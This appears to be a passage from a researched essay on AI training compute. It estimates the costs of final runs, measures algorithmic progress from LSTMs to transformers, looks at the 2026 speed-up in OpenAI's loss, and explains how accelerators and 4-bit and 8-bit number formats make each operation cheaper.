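Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu took the totals from those filings but had to estimate the cost of the final runs from each released model's FLOPs. They assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They also assumed that a company pays for a model's compute about three months before releasing it.

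The result for MiniMax depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share spent on final runs to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is a little too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

These are shares of spending. A final run's share of the computation is usually larger, because chips have lower utilisation in experiments, where they sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix errors. If a final run takes 10% of the spending and has twice the utilisation of the other work, it accounts for 18% of the FLOPs.

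With shares like these, a final run of 10^26 FLOPs would come with roughly 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOPs of other research, some of which also benefits later models. An estimate of the computation needed to develop the first human-level system should include that research. For a company that copies the method later, the final run is closer to the right figure. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders' published work or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. The data do not settle whether Denain and Wu were right, because although MiniMax has the highest share of the three, Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's.

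### How near these systems are to human level

The best models of 2026 already perform at or above human level on some expert tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

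The same model does much worse on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, using a setting that allows more computation on each task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

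GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all of a set of hard physics problems and still fail about four in five freelance projects. The physics problems are well defined, with one correct final answer each. A freelance project has to produce something the client can use, and one bad flaw can make the whole product unacceptable. Developers can also train a model much more easily on problems with checkable answers than on work that someone has to judge.

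Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% does not mean it is 41.3% of the way to human level, because the human score on this test is probably below 100%. A second freelancer given the same projects would presumably fall short of the first on some of them. However, a freelancer whose work was acceptable only two times in five would soon lose their clients.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The tasks came from a single employer and were mostly research and analysis, but of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring whether a company could replace an employee with a model.

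It is harder to say how much training compute each level of ability took, because the developers of the best models have not published their totals. Training compute of 10^26 FLOPs was enough to produce the skills of the best Claude models below McCandlish's limit, subject to the reservation about distillation. If Nesov is right about which models those are, they are strong systems from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, but not the ones with the highest scores above.

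Matching a paid freelancer on about 40% of projects appears to have taken between 10^26 and a little over 10^27 FLOPs in total. That range comes from the outside estimates for Fable 5 and Mythos, and Fable 5.2 may have had further training. As a rough upper limit, Anthropic would have performed about 7 × 10^27 FLOPs if it had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for 90 days, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. The real total must be well below that, because Anthropic was also serving customers and running experiments.

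The computation behind the physics result is harder to estimate because OpenAI has given no total for GPT-6 Astra. The same calculation for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 gives about 10^28 FLOPs, and the company has added chips since. No publicly tested model has been shown to do a whole job to an employer's standard, so there is not even an upper limit on the computation that requires. Cotra's anchors, the lowest of which is 10^28 FLOPs, therefore remain untested, although systems trained with less than that can do a large share of some kinds of professional work.

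A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence about how much compute the task needs than a success would be. When Mazeika and colleagues published the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 had been available for three months, and no agent they tested scored above 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored more than sixteen times as high. Nesov's estimate for Fable 5 suggests that Fable 5.2 may have needed no more training compute than Grok 4.

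## Better methods that need fewer operations

If Fable 5.2 needed no more training compute than Grok 4, its advantage must come largely from better methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress. They measure it by choosing a score and comparing how many FLOPs older and newer methods need to reach it. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 10 means the newer method reaches the same score with a tenth of the operations.

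### From image recognition to language

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times fewer FLOPs, a halving about every 15 months. For comparison, they cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and mathematical problem-solving. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Grace considered that range optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure fields that are improving quickly.

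Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling formula that accounts for better methods over time as well as larger models and more data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. But growth in compute improved language models more than better methods did.

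Later papers often convert this result into a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, but the interval is too wide for that figure to be very informative. Over eleven years, a halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 700-fold, and a halving every 5 months gives nearly 90 million-fold.

The statistical method can also overstate progress. The models of 2023 were both newer and much larger than those of 2012, so a statistical fit can attribute to time a gain that depended on size. A 2025 analysis by Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by a factor of about ten.

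### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000 by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested:

- the activation function, a simple nonlinear function applied to each layer's totals
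- the way the model marks each token's position
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers passed between layers within a steady range
- the learning-rate schedule
- the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights

Normalisation and the optimiser made the most difference, but each gave less than a twofold improvement. The choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered.

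The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the earlier type of network with the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold total, but Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold gain when they made all the changes together. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

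Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer can access every earlier token directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

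The gap widens because the two methods improve at different rates. In both, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, but the transformer's power is larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. With C for compute, that implies

gain over an LSTM ∝ C^(ln 1.63 / ln 4.1) = C^0.35

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.2. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the results are:

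| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The product is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. At that rate, the number of operations needed halves every 11 months, which is within the interval Ho and colleagues gave.

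The first row extrapolates a long way from these experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Training it on Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOPs, roughly 100,000 times less than the scale in the table. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two powers by 25% either way, the two largest items still made up most of the total. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers.

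### Why one yearly rate misleads

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each with more compute than the last. Its methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. But the same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, so the methods show no improvement against that baseline.

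Developers with little compute have gained much less from the same discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the whole period brought about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOPs, compared with a 32-fold hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law.

This affects updates to old estimates of the compute that human-level AI needs. Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, which already included the transformer. Dividing her totals by a yearly rate of improvement measured against LSTMs would count the transformer's gains twice.

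A common model of AI progress multiplies training compute by a single number for the quality of the algorithms. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this model because most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. A sudden large improvement in algorithms would then bring limited benefits until developers acquired more chips.

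Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts the point but thinks its practical effect is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that AI companies compare each new method with what they were using a few months earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so dependence on scale would hardly inflate the measured gain. If he is right about how companies measure, this answers the objection for their internal figures, but the objection still applies to an average taken over eleven years. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle this.

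### Where the savings come from

The transformer is the change of architecture known to have saved the most computation. Building one didn't require an earlier model trained with a lot of compute, but recognising that such a method is better can take a lot of compute. A method whose advantage grows with scale may do little better than the old one in a small experiment, or even do worse, so a developer with little compute could discard it.

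Once developers know the right ratio of parameters to data, applying it takes no extra resources. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.993 for DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A model with about 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, compared with Gopher's 5 × 10^23. The factor of 3.7 in the table comes from a similar calculation, which assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022, although for many models nobody outside the company knows how the developer chose the size.

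For mixture-of-experts, Gundlach and colleagues take a gain of 2 from the literature. DeepSeek-V3 uses only an eighteenth of its parameters for each token, but the gain is much smaller than 18 because it is measured at equal performance. A mixture-of-experts generally does less well than a model that uses the same total number of parameters on every token, so the developer has to make the whole model larger to compensate. The gain may also depend on scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented figures of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 at 10^25. If the real pattern is similar, a constant factor of 2 is too low for the largest models.

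Estimates of the gain from better data vary more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a public model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOPs each. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss would not be a fair measure for models trained on different text. Newer data brought a gain of 12.0, and newer model recipes brought a gain of 3.7.

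Gundlach and colleagues attribute at most a threefold gain to data, because most older web data sets were within a factor of 3 of one another in a 2024 comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. The creators of the best new data set in that comparison claimed a tenfold gain. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Patel and Han start in 2019, after the switch to transformers, and train small models, which would hide any gain that grows with scale. Their result supports the view that changes to the transformer since 2019 have saved little computation at small scale, but it cannot show that data matters more than architecture in a run of 10^26 FLOPs.

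Collecting and filtering web text does not require a powerful model. Synthetic text does, because an existing model has to write it.

Distillation always depends on an earlier model, the "teacher". The smaller "student" can train on text the teacher generated, or learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the one token that came next, because they also show which alternatives were nearly as good.

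How much computation this saves depends on whether the teacher's share is included. Suppose that the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student, that it writes all the student's training text, and that both models train on the same number of tokens. For each student parameter and each token, the FLOPs are:

| Step | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 60 |
| Writing the text with the teacher | 20 |
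| Training the student | 6 |

The student's own training is 7% of the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student's developer would count the last two rows and could leave out the first. In practice the teacher often writes only a small part of the text, and the computation used to train it can be divided among many students. Distillation can therefore produce a second system with a given ability using much less computation than the first, which had no stronger model to learn from.

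### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Pachocki's figures for OpenAI suggest that pretraining sped up sharply in 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

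Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take about six months. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

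Scaling laws give a rough idea of how much effective compute (FLOPs multiplied by the gain from better methods) each trend would require. The answer depends on the lowest possible loss for OpenAI's code, which is unknown. Starting from a loss of 0.90 and using Chinchilla's power of 0.154, the growth in effective compute per year would have to be:

| Trend | If the floor is 0 | If the floor is 0.5 |
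|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2025 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| After February 2026 | 3.4 times | 25 times |

Gundlach and colleagues measured a power of 0.093 in their small models. With that value, the first row becomes 1.3 to 1.8 times and the second becomes 8 to 200 times. So the 2026 trend might require an extraordinary improvement in methods, or the fivefold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI reports for frontier models might be enough to explain it. Under every assumption, the loss fell much more slowly before 2026 than that growth in compute would predict.

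gw (2026), a LessWrong commenter, gives a simple explanation for both halves of the curve in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming together at once. The company also had spare computing power by then, and could follow Spud with several larger runs. On this account, much of the speed-up comes from clearing a backlog and would not last. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that any alternative has to explain the curve better.

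Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Methods may still have improved while the loss was flat. If a company releases a model that matches its predecessor's loss but needs much less computation, it has made algorithmic progress that a chart of loss against time cannot show. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs in place of dates.

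The way loss was measured may have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide progress in 2024 and make the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

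The choice of test text matters too. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in training data. A model that trains on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it hasn't improved at anything else.

Two broader measures, Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's own index, do not speed up at that point, according to Techkoll. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. Progress in that skill could have kept scores rising while the loss was flat. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among models anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's index rose even with the loss held fixed, about half as fast as the scores of the best such models. Roughly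 half of these models' recent progress therefore seems to come from outside pretraining.

Public research had not sped up noticeably by the summer either. A METR note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), tracked efficiency records for seven problems, including training a small language model called nanoGPT and an image classifier. None showed a clear acceleration, although language models had contributed to the nanoGPT and image classifier records. Another of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has dropped since then, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The companies' private methods may also have improved faster than the public ones.

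After Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, METR added a comparison to its analysis and concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's curve bends less partly because its loss kept falling in the earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

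gw's explanation would predict a milder bend at the company without a long stall. Some real acceleration may remain, since 机器之心 reports a large further drop in loss for the internal model that Anthropic dated to November. Anthropic has not said how much compute that model used. If it was another run below 10^26 FLOPs, nearly all of the drop would be due to algorithmic progress, but a run ten times larger could explain much of it without new methods.

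## How accelerators make each operation cheaper

Better methods reduce the number of operations a training run needs, while better chips reduce the time, energy and money each operation takes. Accelerators do this mainly by using less energy on everything other than the arithmetic itself and by working with numbers that have fewer bits.

### Where an ordinary processor's energy goes

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, works through a list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers. For each one, it fetches the instruction, decodes it, fetches the numbers, does the arithmetic and stores the result. The arithmetic uses very little of the energy. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, a 2020 article by Dally, Turakhia and Han, adding two 32-bit whole numbers uses 63 femtojoules (63 × 10^-15 joules). The complete add instruction on an ARM A-15, a processor for phones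 and tablets, uses over 250,000 femtojoules, about 4,000 times as much.

The A-15 guesses which instructions will come next and reorders them, which makes it faster but uses more energy. Simpler processors have less overhead. Lecture slides from MIT (2023) divide the energy of a small embedded processor into 42% for supplying instructions, 28% for supplying data, 24% for clock and control, and 6% for arithmetic. Slides from IIT Guwahati give the example of an add instruction that takes 70 picojoules (70 × 10^-12 joules). Reading the instruction takes 25 picojoules, reading the numbers takes 6, and control takes most of the rest. A circuit that can only add needs less than 1 picojoule.

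A CPU needs this machinery because its next step may depend on the result of the last one. A neural network repeats the same multiply-add billions of times in a predictable order, so a single instruction can start many operations. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, puts the overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction, however much arithmetic it starts. For 16-bit numbers and an older manufacturing process, that gives:

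| One instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead, picojoules | Total per operation, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 16 |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Multiplication of two 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

The matrix instruction runs on a circuit called a tensor core, which Nvidia introduced with its V100 chip in 2017. The tensor core uses a fourteenth of the energy per operation, and overhead falls from 95% of the total energy to 21%.

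### A small multiplication, step by step

Google's accelerator, the TPU (tensor processing unit), uses a larger grid of arithmetic units called a systolic array. Kung (1982), in *Why Systolic Architectures?*, compared the flow of data through such a grid to blood circulating from the heart, and its division of labour to a car assembly line. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google started work on the TPU in 2013, after projecting that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

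Suppose a tiny network layer has the weights 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row, and processes the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4). It outputs (19, 22) and (43, 50). For example, 19 is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

In a 2×2 grid, each cell first loads one weight and keeps it. The inputs then enter from the left. At each step, a cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the total from the cell above, and passes the new total down and the input to the right. The second number of each input enters one step after the first, so that it reaches each cell at the same time as the matching total from above.

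| Step | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The grid does eight multiplications, as many as a CPU would, so the FLOP count is the same, but the grid reads from memory less often. A CPU that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would need 16 reads, while the grid needs eight because it fetches each weight and each input only once. The running totals go straight to the next cell.

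The saving grows with the size of the grid. Google's first TPU has a grid of 256 × 256 cells, so the chip reads each input number once and uses it in 256 multiplications. Jouppi and colleagues chose this design because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic. The control circuits occupy only 2% of the chip.

In the small example, the cells are busy only half the time because the grid takes time to fill and empty. With a thousand inputs instead of two, they would be busy 99.8% of the time. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) notes that Google's design can keep streaming inputs past the same weights. Nvidia's tensor cores cannot do this because their weights move through the array too.

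A larger grid is also harder to fill. Google's engineers chose 128×128 grids for their training TPUs after comparing one 256×256 grid with sets of smaller grids that had the same total number of cells. Norrie and Patil (2020) report that four 128×128 grids achieved 1.6 times the utilisation of the single large grid. Sixteen 64×64 grids achieved only slightly more, 1.7 times, and would have used each number they read half as often as the 128×128 grids.

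The first TPU could perform 92 trillion operations per second (65,536 cells × 2 operations × 700 million steps per second). It did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the CPUs and GPUs Google was using at the time. CSET equates a thousandfold gain over CPUs with 26 years of ordinary CPU progress, so a 30- to 80-fold gain would equal 13 to 16 years. The grid accounts for only part of this gain, because the TPU also used 8-bit whole numbers where the GPU used longer floating-point ones.

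### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, some bits for an exponent, which sets its size, and some for a fraction, which sets its precision. These are common formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (one of two versions) | 4 | 3 | 448 |
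| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends BF16 over FP16 for training language models, even though BF16 is less precise, with about 2.4 decimal digits against 3.3. BF16 covers a wider range of values. Numbers that arise in training often fall outside FP16's range, and developers then have to rescale them.

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To make these values useful, the chip stores numbers in small blocks that share a scale factor. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses an 8-bit scale factor for each block of 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, a scale factor of 0.02 makes the available values 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 and their negatives. The chip rounds the other numbers in the block to these values.

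A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy it needs grows with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. The energy needed for addition and storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

Epoch AI's rule for whole chips is that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. The H100, for example, runs at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists speeds for the GB200 and GB300, two chips from the next generation, Blackwell. Both are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and no faster at 6 bits than at 8. At 4 bits, the GB200 is four times as fast as at 16 bits and the GB300 is six times as fast.

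These are peak speeds, and real workloads gain less. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation of 39% is relative to the 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek trained the model mostly with 8-bit numbers. Relative to the 8-bit peak, utilisation is only 19%. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that one of its models produced text 2.43 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, less than the four times the rule would suggest. The 4-bit version kept a median of 99.62% of the original's accuracy across 36 benchmarks.

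### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Short numbers are easier to use for running a finished model than for training one. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, and rounding can erase these adjustments or push them all in the same direction. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in a longer format during training and use short numbers only for the large matrix multiplications.

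Training with 8-bit numbers works well. Epoch AI understands that major AI developers now widely use 8-bit formats for training. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) compares three versions of a 16-billion-parameter model after training on 160 billion tokens. Compared with the 16-bit version, the loss was 0.29% higher with 8-bit numbers and 0.61% higher with 4-bit numbers.

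Training at 4 bits needs extra precautions. One is to round at random. In the block with a scale factor of 0.02, the chip would round 0.045 to 0.04 with a probability of 75% and to 0.06 with a probability of 25%, so the average is still 0.045. Another is to keep the most sensitive layers in a format with more bits. Nvidia's engineers found that training broke down when every layer used 4-bit numbers, so for a 12-billion-parameter model they kept 16% of the layers at 16 bits.

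Engineers trained a 4-bit model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. It scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro (62.58% against 62.62%), better on school mathematics problems (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%), though the engineers suspect that the programming gap is partly noise.

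By 2026 Nvidia was using 4-bit training for its largest model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the model, a mixture-of-experts with 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. To compare 4-bit with 16-bit training, Nvidia's engineers copied the model at three points, continued training each copy at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and found an average loss gap below 0.4%. The true gap could be larger, because Nvidia did not train a complete 16-bit version, which might have done better than these copies.

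The result depends heavily on the method's details. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten 4-bit methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. After 160 billion tokens, the gap to 16-bit training ranged from 0.87% to 6.53%. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The gaps were under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and under 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When they used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

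Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better early on. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which extends 4-bit numbers to attention and the optimiser, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a loss gap of 0.84% and nearly the same average accuracy as the 16-bit version. Those results call for caution because the model trained on only 64 billion tokens. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that the gap shrinks as training compute grows, although it did not disappear, and the models tested had at most 324 million parameters.

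By the Chinchilla formula, starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.937, closing a 0.4% gap in loss would take 22% more compute, and closing a 1% gap would take 63% more. Closing a 1.5% gap would take about twice the compute, which would cancel the doubling in speed from 8 to 4 bits. Loss probably exaggerates the damage, since the benchmark scores of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Developers can also narrow the gap by switching to 16 bits for the last part of training. Still, short numbers are an exception to the rule that hardware doesn't change the FLOP count, because a model trained with them may need somewhat more operations to reach the same quality.

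### Why a FLOP in 2026 is smaller than a FLOP in 2016

A 4-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just as a 32-bit one does, so FLOP totals from different years are not directly comparable. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training took 6 × (55 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or 6.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, twice what the same formula gives for DeepSeek-V3. But Nemotron 3 Ultra's operations were mostly at 4 bits and DeepSeek-V3's mostly at 8. Multiplying each operation by its number of bits gives about 2.6 × 10^25 for both runs.

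Part of the growth in training compute since 2016 has come from replacing operations on long numbers with a larger count of operations on shorter ones, which affects comparisons over time. It also affects price comparisons, because a chip can offer more FLOPs per dollar simply by using shorter numbers.

### What an operation costs

Epoch AI's database covers more than 180 accelerators. Since 2015, the speed of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, and energy efficiency has improved by roughly 40% a year. The 40% figure may be a little high. Epoch AI also says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, or 29% growth a year. In its example, the B200 (2024) does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), or 32% growth a year.

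Epoch AI's figure of 17 times more computation per dollar between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022 seems to include a factor of two from shorter numbers. At 16 bits, peak speed rose 47-fold, from 21.2 to 989 trillion FLOP/s, while the price rose from $5,700 to $34,000, so computation per dollar rose only about eightfold. With 8-bit numbers on the H100, the gain is about sixteenfold.

To see what this means for a large training run, suppose that a developer needs 10^26 FLOPs and achieves 40% utilisation. On H100s at 16 bits, the chip-hours are

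10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million.

For the costs, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) suggests a useful life of about five years for the chips and an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The P100 is rated at 300 watts and the H100 at 700 watts.

| | P100, 16-bit | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
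| Chip-hours | 3.3 billion | 70 million | 35 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 1.5 million | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of the chips' purchase price | $426 million | $54 million | $27 million |
| Electricity for the chips | $98 million | $4.9 million | $2.5 million |

The comparison is too favourable to the P100, because nobody could have kept 1.5 million of them working together at 40% utilisation. It also leaves out servers, networks and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The 16-bit run on H100s would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

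### How much room is left

Dally breaks down a thousandfold increase in the speed of Nvidia's chips for running neural networks between 2012 and 2022. Shorter numbers contributed a factor of 16, instructions that do more work a factor of 12.5, better manufacturing 2.5, and skipping zeros 2. Chip designers cannot repeat the two largest gains in full. Numbers have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and a 2-bit number can take at most four values. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains from lower precision to have been gone by 2025. Instruction overhead already accounted for only about a fifth of the energy used by the V100's tensor cores, so removing it completely would save no more than that.

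Improvements in manufacturing also help less than they used to. Until about 2004, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors, so a chip of a given size used no more power than before. Google's Norm Jouppi points out that power use per unit of area has risen with each generation since then.

Ho and colleagues estimated how far energy efficiency could still improve with present transistor technology. They added up the two main uses of energy in an operation:

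energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The first part is the energy for switching transistors. A switch probably needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to be reliable, and the estimate assumes 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation. The second part is the energy for charging the wires between transistors. The estimate assumes wires of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

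The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the 2022 H100 at equal precision. This could be off by a factor of about five either way, so the remaining gain could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps improving by 29 to 40% a year, chips would reach the 207-fold gain between about 2038 and 2043.

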